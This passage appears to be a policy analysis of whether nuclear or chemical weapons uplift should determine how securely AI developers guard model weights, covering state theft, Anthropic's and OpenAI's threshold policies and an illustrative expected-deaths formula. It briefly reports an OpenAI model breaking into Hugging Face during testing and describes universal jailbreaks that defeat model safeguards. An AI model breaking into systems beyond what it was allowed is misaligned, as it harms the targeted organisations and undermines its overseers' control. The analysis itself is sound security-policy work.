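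The assumed number of attempts matters just as much. At one attempt every 20 years, there is only a 39 percent chance that anyone tries in a given decade, so the 33 percent risk in the fastest scenario means that almost every attempt goes unnoticed. The 76 percent figure depends on the assumption that many more governments would then try. One of the paper's sensitivity results also looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by its own equations the risk would fall by about 6 percent.

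The simulation has no step for whether an undetected programme works, so a failure like Libya's would count as much as a success. It also does not separate AI from other technologies, or stolen AI from AI that anyone can buy or download. So it gives no estimate of how much risk a developer would prevent by guarding its weights. Its most useful lesson is that better inspections may not be enough if AI progress is fast, but this follows from the growth rates it assumes.

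### Chemical programmes

The material barrier is lower still for chemical weapons, because a state with a chemical industry can make its own precursors. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that cheats risks exposure and punishment, but a shortage of precursors is unlikely to stop it.

A lack of expertise has not stopped states from making chemical weapons either. In the 1980s, while its nuclear scientists were missing deadlines, Iraq produced chemical weapons in quantity and used them against Iran. Libya, which never managed to enrich uranium for a bomb, made more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent. Both governments had weak institutions, yet they made these weapons decades before modern AI. A stolen model would therefore add little to most states' ability to make known chemical agents.

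A stolen model could help more with developing new chemical weapons than with making existing ones, because a government with a chemical weapons programme has the staff and facilities to follow up the model's suggestions. How much AI would speed up such work is unknown.

### Karnofsky's tripwire

In 2024, Karnofsky proposed six capabilities as tripwires, meaning abilities that should trigger stronger protection once an AI model has them. One is the ability to help state programmes develop, produce and deploy chemical or biological weapons of mass destruction. He described a model that could raise several "moderately resourced" state programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts as of 2023. He worried that a secret programme could consult an AI model more easily, and with less risk of discovery, than it could recruit leading scientists. If more countries had such weapons, the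 danger of war or an accidental release would increase.

He thought this tripwire might call for stronger protection than the one for amateurs, enough to withstand state-backed theft of the weights. To test for it, evaluators would give people with the skills of a second-tier weapons programme safe tasks that normally require top experts, and see whether the AI model helped them match those experts. He cited the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent, though his tripwire excludes nuclear weapons.

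Karnofsky's omission of nuclear weapons is weak support for the argument from material controls. He chose his four broad subjects (chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and autonomy) because companies and evaluators already worked on them. He did not say that he had considered nuclear weapons and ruled them out. His damage estimates were rough, and he presented the whole list as a sketch that further analysis might overturn. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

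The tripwire is harder to defend for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Karnofsky supported his claim about the potential damage by comparing it with that of pandemics, which a chemical weapon can't cause. Iraq and Syria had already killed large numbers of people with chemical weapons without AI, so AI would provide uplift to a similar state only if it helped the state make something considerably worse than sarin.

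Another of Karnofsky's tripwires could matter more for the security of weights. It is a model that would raise a moderately resourced state's hackers to the standard of the best intelligence services, especially for stealing future AI models or disabling infrastructure. He warned that a state which stole one generation of weights might find the next easier to steal. A threshold state that couldn't break into a well-guarded developer today might manage it with a stolen model's help. The developer's best protection for a model with nuclear expertise might then be to secure an earlier model that was good at hacking.

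### From a state to a terrorist group

A state that steals weights may not keep them to itself. Centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan took from one European company ended up in Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Weights are easier to copy than centrifuge parts, and they can be sent abroad without passing through customs.

Most governments would have good reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves. They would lose their advantage by sharing it, and a group they gave it to might later turn on them. Leaks the government didn't intend may be more likely than deliberate sharing. Its security could be worse than the developer's was, and a discontented official could sell a copy.

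Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 1 in 5 chance of stealing the weights, and that a particular group then has a 1 in 10 chance of getting them. The group's chance of obtaining the model this way is 1 in 50. In the earlier nuclear example, perfect advice added 1 in 4,000 to a group's chance of success. Multiplying that by 1 in 50 gives 1 in 200,000. The same calculation for the chemical example, where AI help added 1 in 200, gives 1 in 10,000.

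These figures are for one group, and a copy of the weights posted on the internet would reach every group at once. That would be a strong reason to worry about a model with dangerous biological abilities, because many more people could obtain the materials to act on its advice. For a nuclear attack, each group would still need fissile material. State theft therefore weakens the nuclear argument where the state has fissile material but lacks expertise, but a leak from that state would not give a terrorist group the material it needs. A government that wanted such a group to have a bomb would have to supply uranium or plutonium, which it could do without stealing an AI model.

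## Should nuclear or chemical uplift ever set the security level?

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company promises or recommends stronger protection for a model. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Nuclear weapons now have a much smaller role in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies than they did at first. OpenAI's reasons for the change partly match the argument from material controls, but Anthropic has given no reasons.

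### Anthropic's thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together under two thresholds. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use any of these weapons. Anthropic then had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included securing the weights against theft by non-state attackers. A model reached the upper threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected such a model to require ASL-4, which would protect the weights against theft by states.

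Under those rules nuclear uplift could set the security level by itself. A model that enabled a physics graduate to build a bomb would have crossed the lower threshold even if it could not help with biology. In practice nuclear weapons seem to have mattered little. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and later described the part that governs public use as mainly about chemical and biological weapons.

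Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The table lists the thresholds that affect weight security.

| What the model can do | Weight security that Anthropic recommends to the industry |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
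| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 | Roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security | Roughly SL4 |

These are recommendations for all developers, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them unilaterally. For both kinds of weapon, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. So Anthropic hasn't promised SL4 even for a model that crosses the threshold for new weapons.

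Anthropic doesn't explain in its changelog why it removed the references to nuclear weapons. The February 2026 entry describes the change as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons either. The company may have decided that fissile material is too scarce for AI advice to matter much, found nuclear ability too hard to test, or concluded that its classifier for nuclear conversations was enough. Without a stated reason, the change is weak evidence for the argument from material controls.

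An older changelog entry does address theft. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the lower CBRN threshold was about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects. Jailbreaking a model is certainly easier than stealing its weights. But a company can repair its filters after a jailbreak, whereas a thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model permanently.

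Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons, which contradicts the argument's third step. But its threshold for these new weapons covers only those that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Chemical uplift alone seems unlikely to reach that level, since chemical agents aren't contagious. The SL4 recommendation is therefore in effect about biology, even though the threshold's name includes chemical weapons.

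Nuclear weapons could still affect the security level through the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's examples of fields that affect international security are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A model that could do the work of a top team of weapons designers would seem to meet the threshold. But for now Anthropic tests only for the ability to automate AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. A model could therefore in principle cross the threshold in weapons research without these tests detecting it.

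### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI has explained its decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories, which have thresholds and required protections, and research categories, which the company is still studying. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the AI ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
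- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in the sense that the same attacker could not have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could stop it once it had begun.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to its research categories. It wrote that building a working weapon requires considerable, classified expertise and that builders also face physical barriers, such as getting fissile material and special equipment. It added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

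If material is scarce, the risk is low, which is the argument from material controls. If the work is classified, OpenAI can't measure the risk, which might be low or high. Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion but most clearly fail the measurement criterion. A company that can't test for an ability has little basis for deciding that the ability never needs strong security, so only the scarcity of material supports the argument.

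OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear questions. Its research category covers any model that could significantly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat while remaining undetected. If a model did this, OpenAI would strengthen its protections in consultation with the US government, but it hasn't specified a security level in advance.

OpenAI still tracks chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI then requires stronger security controls. But the company relies mainly on biological tests to decide whether a model has reached this threshold, because a biological attack could do more harm. This shortcut is reasonable for a general-purpose model that is at least as good at biology as at chemistry, but it would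 fail for a model that was good only at chemistry.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, approached the framework's top threshold for cyber ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Neither event involved nuclear or chemical materials.

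### What the law keeps in scope

Developers also have legal duties, which cover more than their own policies do. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers all four kinds of CBRN risk.

The legal document also sets a much lower bar for harm. It covers any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, which killed around 90 people, would pass the death threshold. The Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13, would qualify only if its losses reached $1 billion. A dirty bomb in a business district might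 kill nobody and still cost that much in evacuation and cleanup.

The wider scope has little effect on weight security, however. OpenAI repeats its reasoning about fissile material almost word for word, and the upper two of its three CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. It says it will keep developing ways to assess nuclear and radiological risks. It lists security measures for unreleased weights, including encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and limits on outgoing connections, but none depends on a CBRN tier or corresponds to a RAND level. A developer can therefore report on nuclear risk every year without the findings ever affecting how it stores the weights.

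Anthropic handles the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the absence of nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy doesn't mean the company ignores them.

### A worked comparison

The policies rank nuclear, chemical and biological risks without any arithmetic. A simple formula makes the ranking easier to examine:

Extra deaths per attempt = H × (m₁k₁ − m₀k₀)

H is the number of deaths if an attack succeeds, m is the chance that the attackers obtain the material, and k is the chance that, once they have it, they know enough to carry out the attack, including delivery. The subscript 0 means without the AI model and 1 means with it. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the parts of the formula interact.

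| Case | H | m | k | Extra deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 → 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Chemical | 20 | 0.3 | 0.05 → 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Biological | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.001 → 0.01 | 2,700 |
| Nuclear, if AI also helps to obtain material | 100,000 | 0.0001 → 0.001 | 0.05 → 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Biological, if screening of DNA orders works very well | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 → 0.01 | 27 |

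In the first row, the attackers have one chance in 10,000 of obtaining fissile material. AI raises the chance that they could use it from 5 to 50 percent, so their overall chance of success rises by 0.0001 × 0.45, or about 1 in 22,000. If a successful attack kills 100,000 people, that increase adds 4.5 expected deaths.

AI multiplies k by ten in every row, so the differences between the rows come from the other numbers. If attackers knew everything they needed, the average number of deaths per attempt (H × m) would be 10 for nuclear weapons, 6 for chemical and 300,000 for biological. Biological attacks start with far lower odds of technical success, but this offsets only part of the gap.

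In this example, nuclear and chemical uplift are similarly small. Nuclear uplift is limited by scarce material, while chemical uplift is small because each attack does limited harm. Tighter precursor controls don't explain the chemical result, since the attackers can probably buy what they need.

The value of H for chemical weapons is close to the death toll in Tokyo. A more effective attack could kill many more people, but it would also be harder to carry out. If a chemical attack killed 1,000 people and the attackers' odds of technical success were as low as in the biological row, the result would again be 2.7. A chemical attack would look much worse only if AI made mass production and dispersal likely, not just possible.

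The nuclear result depends heavily on m. The earlier nuclear illustration used a chance of 1 in 1,000, which would raise the result from 4.5 to 45. Both values of m are guesses, and public evidence can't rule out either.

Help with getting the material has a larger effect when combined with better knowledge, because each makes the other more useful. Better knowledge adds 4.5 deaths per attempt on its own, and so does a tenfold better chance of getting the material, but together they add 49.5. A developer who assessed the two kinds of help separately and added the results would get 9, less than a fifth of the true figure.

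The ranking of nuclear and biological risk can also change. If screening removes 99 percent of attackers' chance of getting a pathogen, the biological figure falls to 27, below the nuclear figure of 49.5. If screening removed only 90 percent, the biological figure would be 270. The priority both companies give to biology therefore depends partly on weak biological controls, and they should reconsider it if those controls improve.

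The formula leaves out the number of attempts. Chemical attacks are probably attempted more often than nuclear ones because the ingredients are easier to get. With 100 chemical attempts for each nuclear one, chemical uplift would cause an average of 270 deaths for every 4.5 from nuclear uplift. Comparing averages also equates a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing a city with the near-certain loss of a few lives, and a government might reasonably spend more to avoid the first.

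A developer would calculate the value of better weight security by multiplying the result by the number of attempts and by the reduction in the chance that the attackers get the weights. Suppose there are ten attempts of each kind, and a higher security level cuts that chance by 20 percentage points. The table gives the deaths prevented, valued at $10 million each as before.

| Kind of attack | Deaths prevented | Value |
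|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 9 | $90 million |
| Chemical | 5.4 | $54 million |
| Biological | 5,400 | $54 billion |

On these figures, the biological benefit could justify a very expensive security programme. The nuclear and chemical benefits might justify a good security team, but they would hardly justify years of slower development.

### One file, one security level

A model's weights hold all of its abilities, including those in biology, chemistry and programming, so a thief who copies the weights file gets them all. The developer can't protect the nuclear abilities at SL4 and the rest at SL2. The file needs the highest security level that any of its abilities requires, which can be called the maximum rule.

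If a developer decides that a model's nuclear and chemical abilities require SL2, its biology abilities SL3 and its hacking abilities SL4, the weights need SL4. They would still need SL4 if new tests showed that the nuclear abilities required SL3. Nuclear uplift affects the decision only if it requires a higher level than every other ability does.

Nuclear or chemical uplift probably doesn't set the security level for today's general-purpose models. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for two abilities, developing new pandemic-scale weapons and automating research. Automated AI research calls for especially strong security because a thief could use the model to build better ones. Anthropic writes that faster AI progress could also make all the other threats develop very quickly. Stronger security controls are the only protection OpenAI's framework requires when a model reaches the High threshold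 for AI self-improvement.

AI hacking ability has advanced further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must not develop a Critical model further until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This rule is stricter than either company's requirements for nuclear risk, and it applies to the same model weights.

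The maximum rule is only an approximation, because protecting the weights reduces every risk at once and the total benefit is the sum of those reductions. In the worked comparison, nuclear and chemical uplift raise the total from 2,700 extra deaths per attempt to 2,707.2, an increase of less than 0.3 percent, so ignoring them does no harm. With good screening and AI help in obtaining material, the total is 79.2 (27 + 49.5 + 2.7). Nuclear uplift accounts for 49.5 of that, so ignoring it would miss more than half the total.

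The rule also depends on the developer providing the security that the most demanding ability calls for. Anthropic has not promised to reach SL4 on its own, and RAND doubted in 2024 that anyone could reach SL5. A company whose security falls short of what biology or hacking requires can't dismiss nuclear uplift, which would add to the case for stronger security, though usually not by much.

### A specialised chemistry model

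Under the maximum rule, chemical ability still matters if a model can do little else. A drug company might train a model only to design molecules and plan how to make them. The model would have no dangerous hacking or virology skills, so its chemical ability would have to set the security level for its weights.

Developers already build specialised models with dangerous abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. The abilities that would make a similar model for chemistry useful to industry would also make it dangerous.

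The security level would probably still be modest. Past sarin and chlorine attacks suggest that terrorists would struggle to produce and disperse a chemical agent even with a better list of molecules. SL2 or SL3 would stop most such groups, and much of what those levels require is good practice for any company with valuable trade secrets. A case for SL4 would have to involve a government that wanted a new agent and couldn't design one with its own chemists.

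A specialised model may also be harder to guard, because limits on outgoing data work best when the weights are very large, and a model for a narrow task can be much smaller. Because OpenAI uses biological tests to judge chemical ability, its current method could miss such a model. Separate chemical tests would fix this and cost far less than an isolated data centre.

### A model with classified nuclear data

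Nuclear ability would clearly set the security level for a model trained on classified weapons data, such as a government's records of past nuclear tests. A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and someone who holds the weights can query it for as long as they like. The weights should therefore be protected at least as well as the secrets used to train them, even if nobody has estimated the model's uplift.

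Material controls give little protection here, because the most likely thieves would be other nuclear-armed states, which already have the material and some of the best hackers. Defending against them calls for SL5 on RAND's scale, or as close to it as the owner can get. A weapons laboratory is better able than an AI company to provide this level of security, since it already keeps secret data on isolated networks behind armed guards.

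The exception need not extend to ordinary products if the laboratory trains only its own copy of a model on secret data. The original weights do not change, so the developer can keep guarding them at whatever level their other abilities require. If a company instead trained its main model on classified data, every copy would need protection as a nuclear secret.

A model might also work out classified facts from public sources, as Dobson and Selden did at Livermore. The case for SL5 is weaker in that situation, because another capable model could do the same.

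### Help with getting the material

A general-purpose model could make nuclear uplift important by helping attackers obtain fissile material, as the increase from 4.5 to 49.5 shows. It would help through hacking, planning and deception, which developers don't usually count as nuclear abilities.

The existing thresholds are probably enough to cover hacking. A model that could defeat a nuclear site's computer systems would very likely also reach a cyber threshold, which would already call for strong security.

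Deception is less well covered. Insiders took part in all the known thefts of weapon-usable material, so a model that was unusually good at finding and manipulating employees might matter more than one that understood neutron physics. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 because it judged that the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Its document for regulators includes harmful manipulation, mainly in elections and influence campaigns. In that document, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be the best response.

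Monitoring is a sensible way to handle propaganda on a company's own service, but the company can't monitor a stolen copy. So neither the nuclear tests nor the persuasion rules would lead OpenAI to secure a model's weights because the model was good at recruiting a guard. Nobody has shown that any model has this skill at a dangerous level. Measuring how much a model helps people get past the staff of a simulated high-security site would be more informative than testing it with more questions about weapon physics, and would require no classified design information.

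Even so, a tenfold increase in m is a strong assumption. A model might double the attackers' chance of getting fissile material, which would bring the nuclear result to 9.5 extra deaths per attempt. Planning and persuasion could raise that chance further, but physical barriers at well-guarded sites limit by how much. Governments can also reduce this risk by guarding the material better, which helps whether or not thieves use a model.

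### Open models and stolen ones

All these estimates compare a stolen model with no AI model, not with the open-weight models that attackers can already download. Suppose an open model had already raised k to 0.4 in the nuclear and chemical cases and to 0.008 in the biological one. Per attempt, the stolen model would then add 1 death instead of 4.5 in the nuclear case, 0.6 instead of 2.7 in the chemical case, and 600 instead of 2,700 in the biological case. Each figure falls by 78 percent, so the ranking stays the same.

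Developers have to decide how far other companies' models can justify weaker protection of their own. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in that area. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a comparison with other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

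These conditions are useful because companies could easily abuse the comparison. Each could point to another's model and conclude that its own adds no risk, even if the models together had raised the risk a great deal. But where an equally good open model really is available, spending heavily to keep a stolen copy from terrorists would protect almost nobody.

Theft of model weights is permanent, which is a reason for more security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, rates the misuse of biology, chemistry and hacking as relatively low-stakes for models that customers reach through a company's servers. It argues that small cases of misuse will probably come to light before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model. The company cannot withdraw a stolen copy, so the thief can wait for a better opportunity. The controls that make nuclear and chemical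 advice hard to use today may not last, as the lapse of the American chemical security programme CFATS showed.

The formula can include such a lapse. Suppose attackers with a stolen model make ten nuclear attempts over several years. In nine of them, the chance of getting material is 1 in 10,000, and those nine add 40.5 expected deaths. Before the tenth, a state collapses or a site loses its guards, and the chance rises to 1 in 100. That attempt alone adds 450 expected deaths. A developer who assumed that today's controls would hold throughout would expect 45 extra deaths from all ten attempts instead of 490.5.

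But a stolen copy also goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute cited a lag of only four to eight months between the best private models and open ones. If that lag holds, then when a control lapses five years after a theft, attackers can download a better model than the stolen one, and the theft makes no difference.

The permanence of a weight theft therefore matters most where open models won't catch up with the stolen model. Open models could fail to catch up if their developers stopped publishing the most capable weights, by choice or on government orders. They are also unlikely to catch up with a model trained on classified weapons data, since no open model would have been trained on the same records. A copy of that model could still be valuable to a foreign weapons programme decades after the theft.
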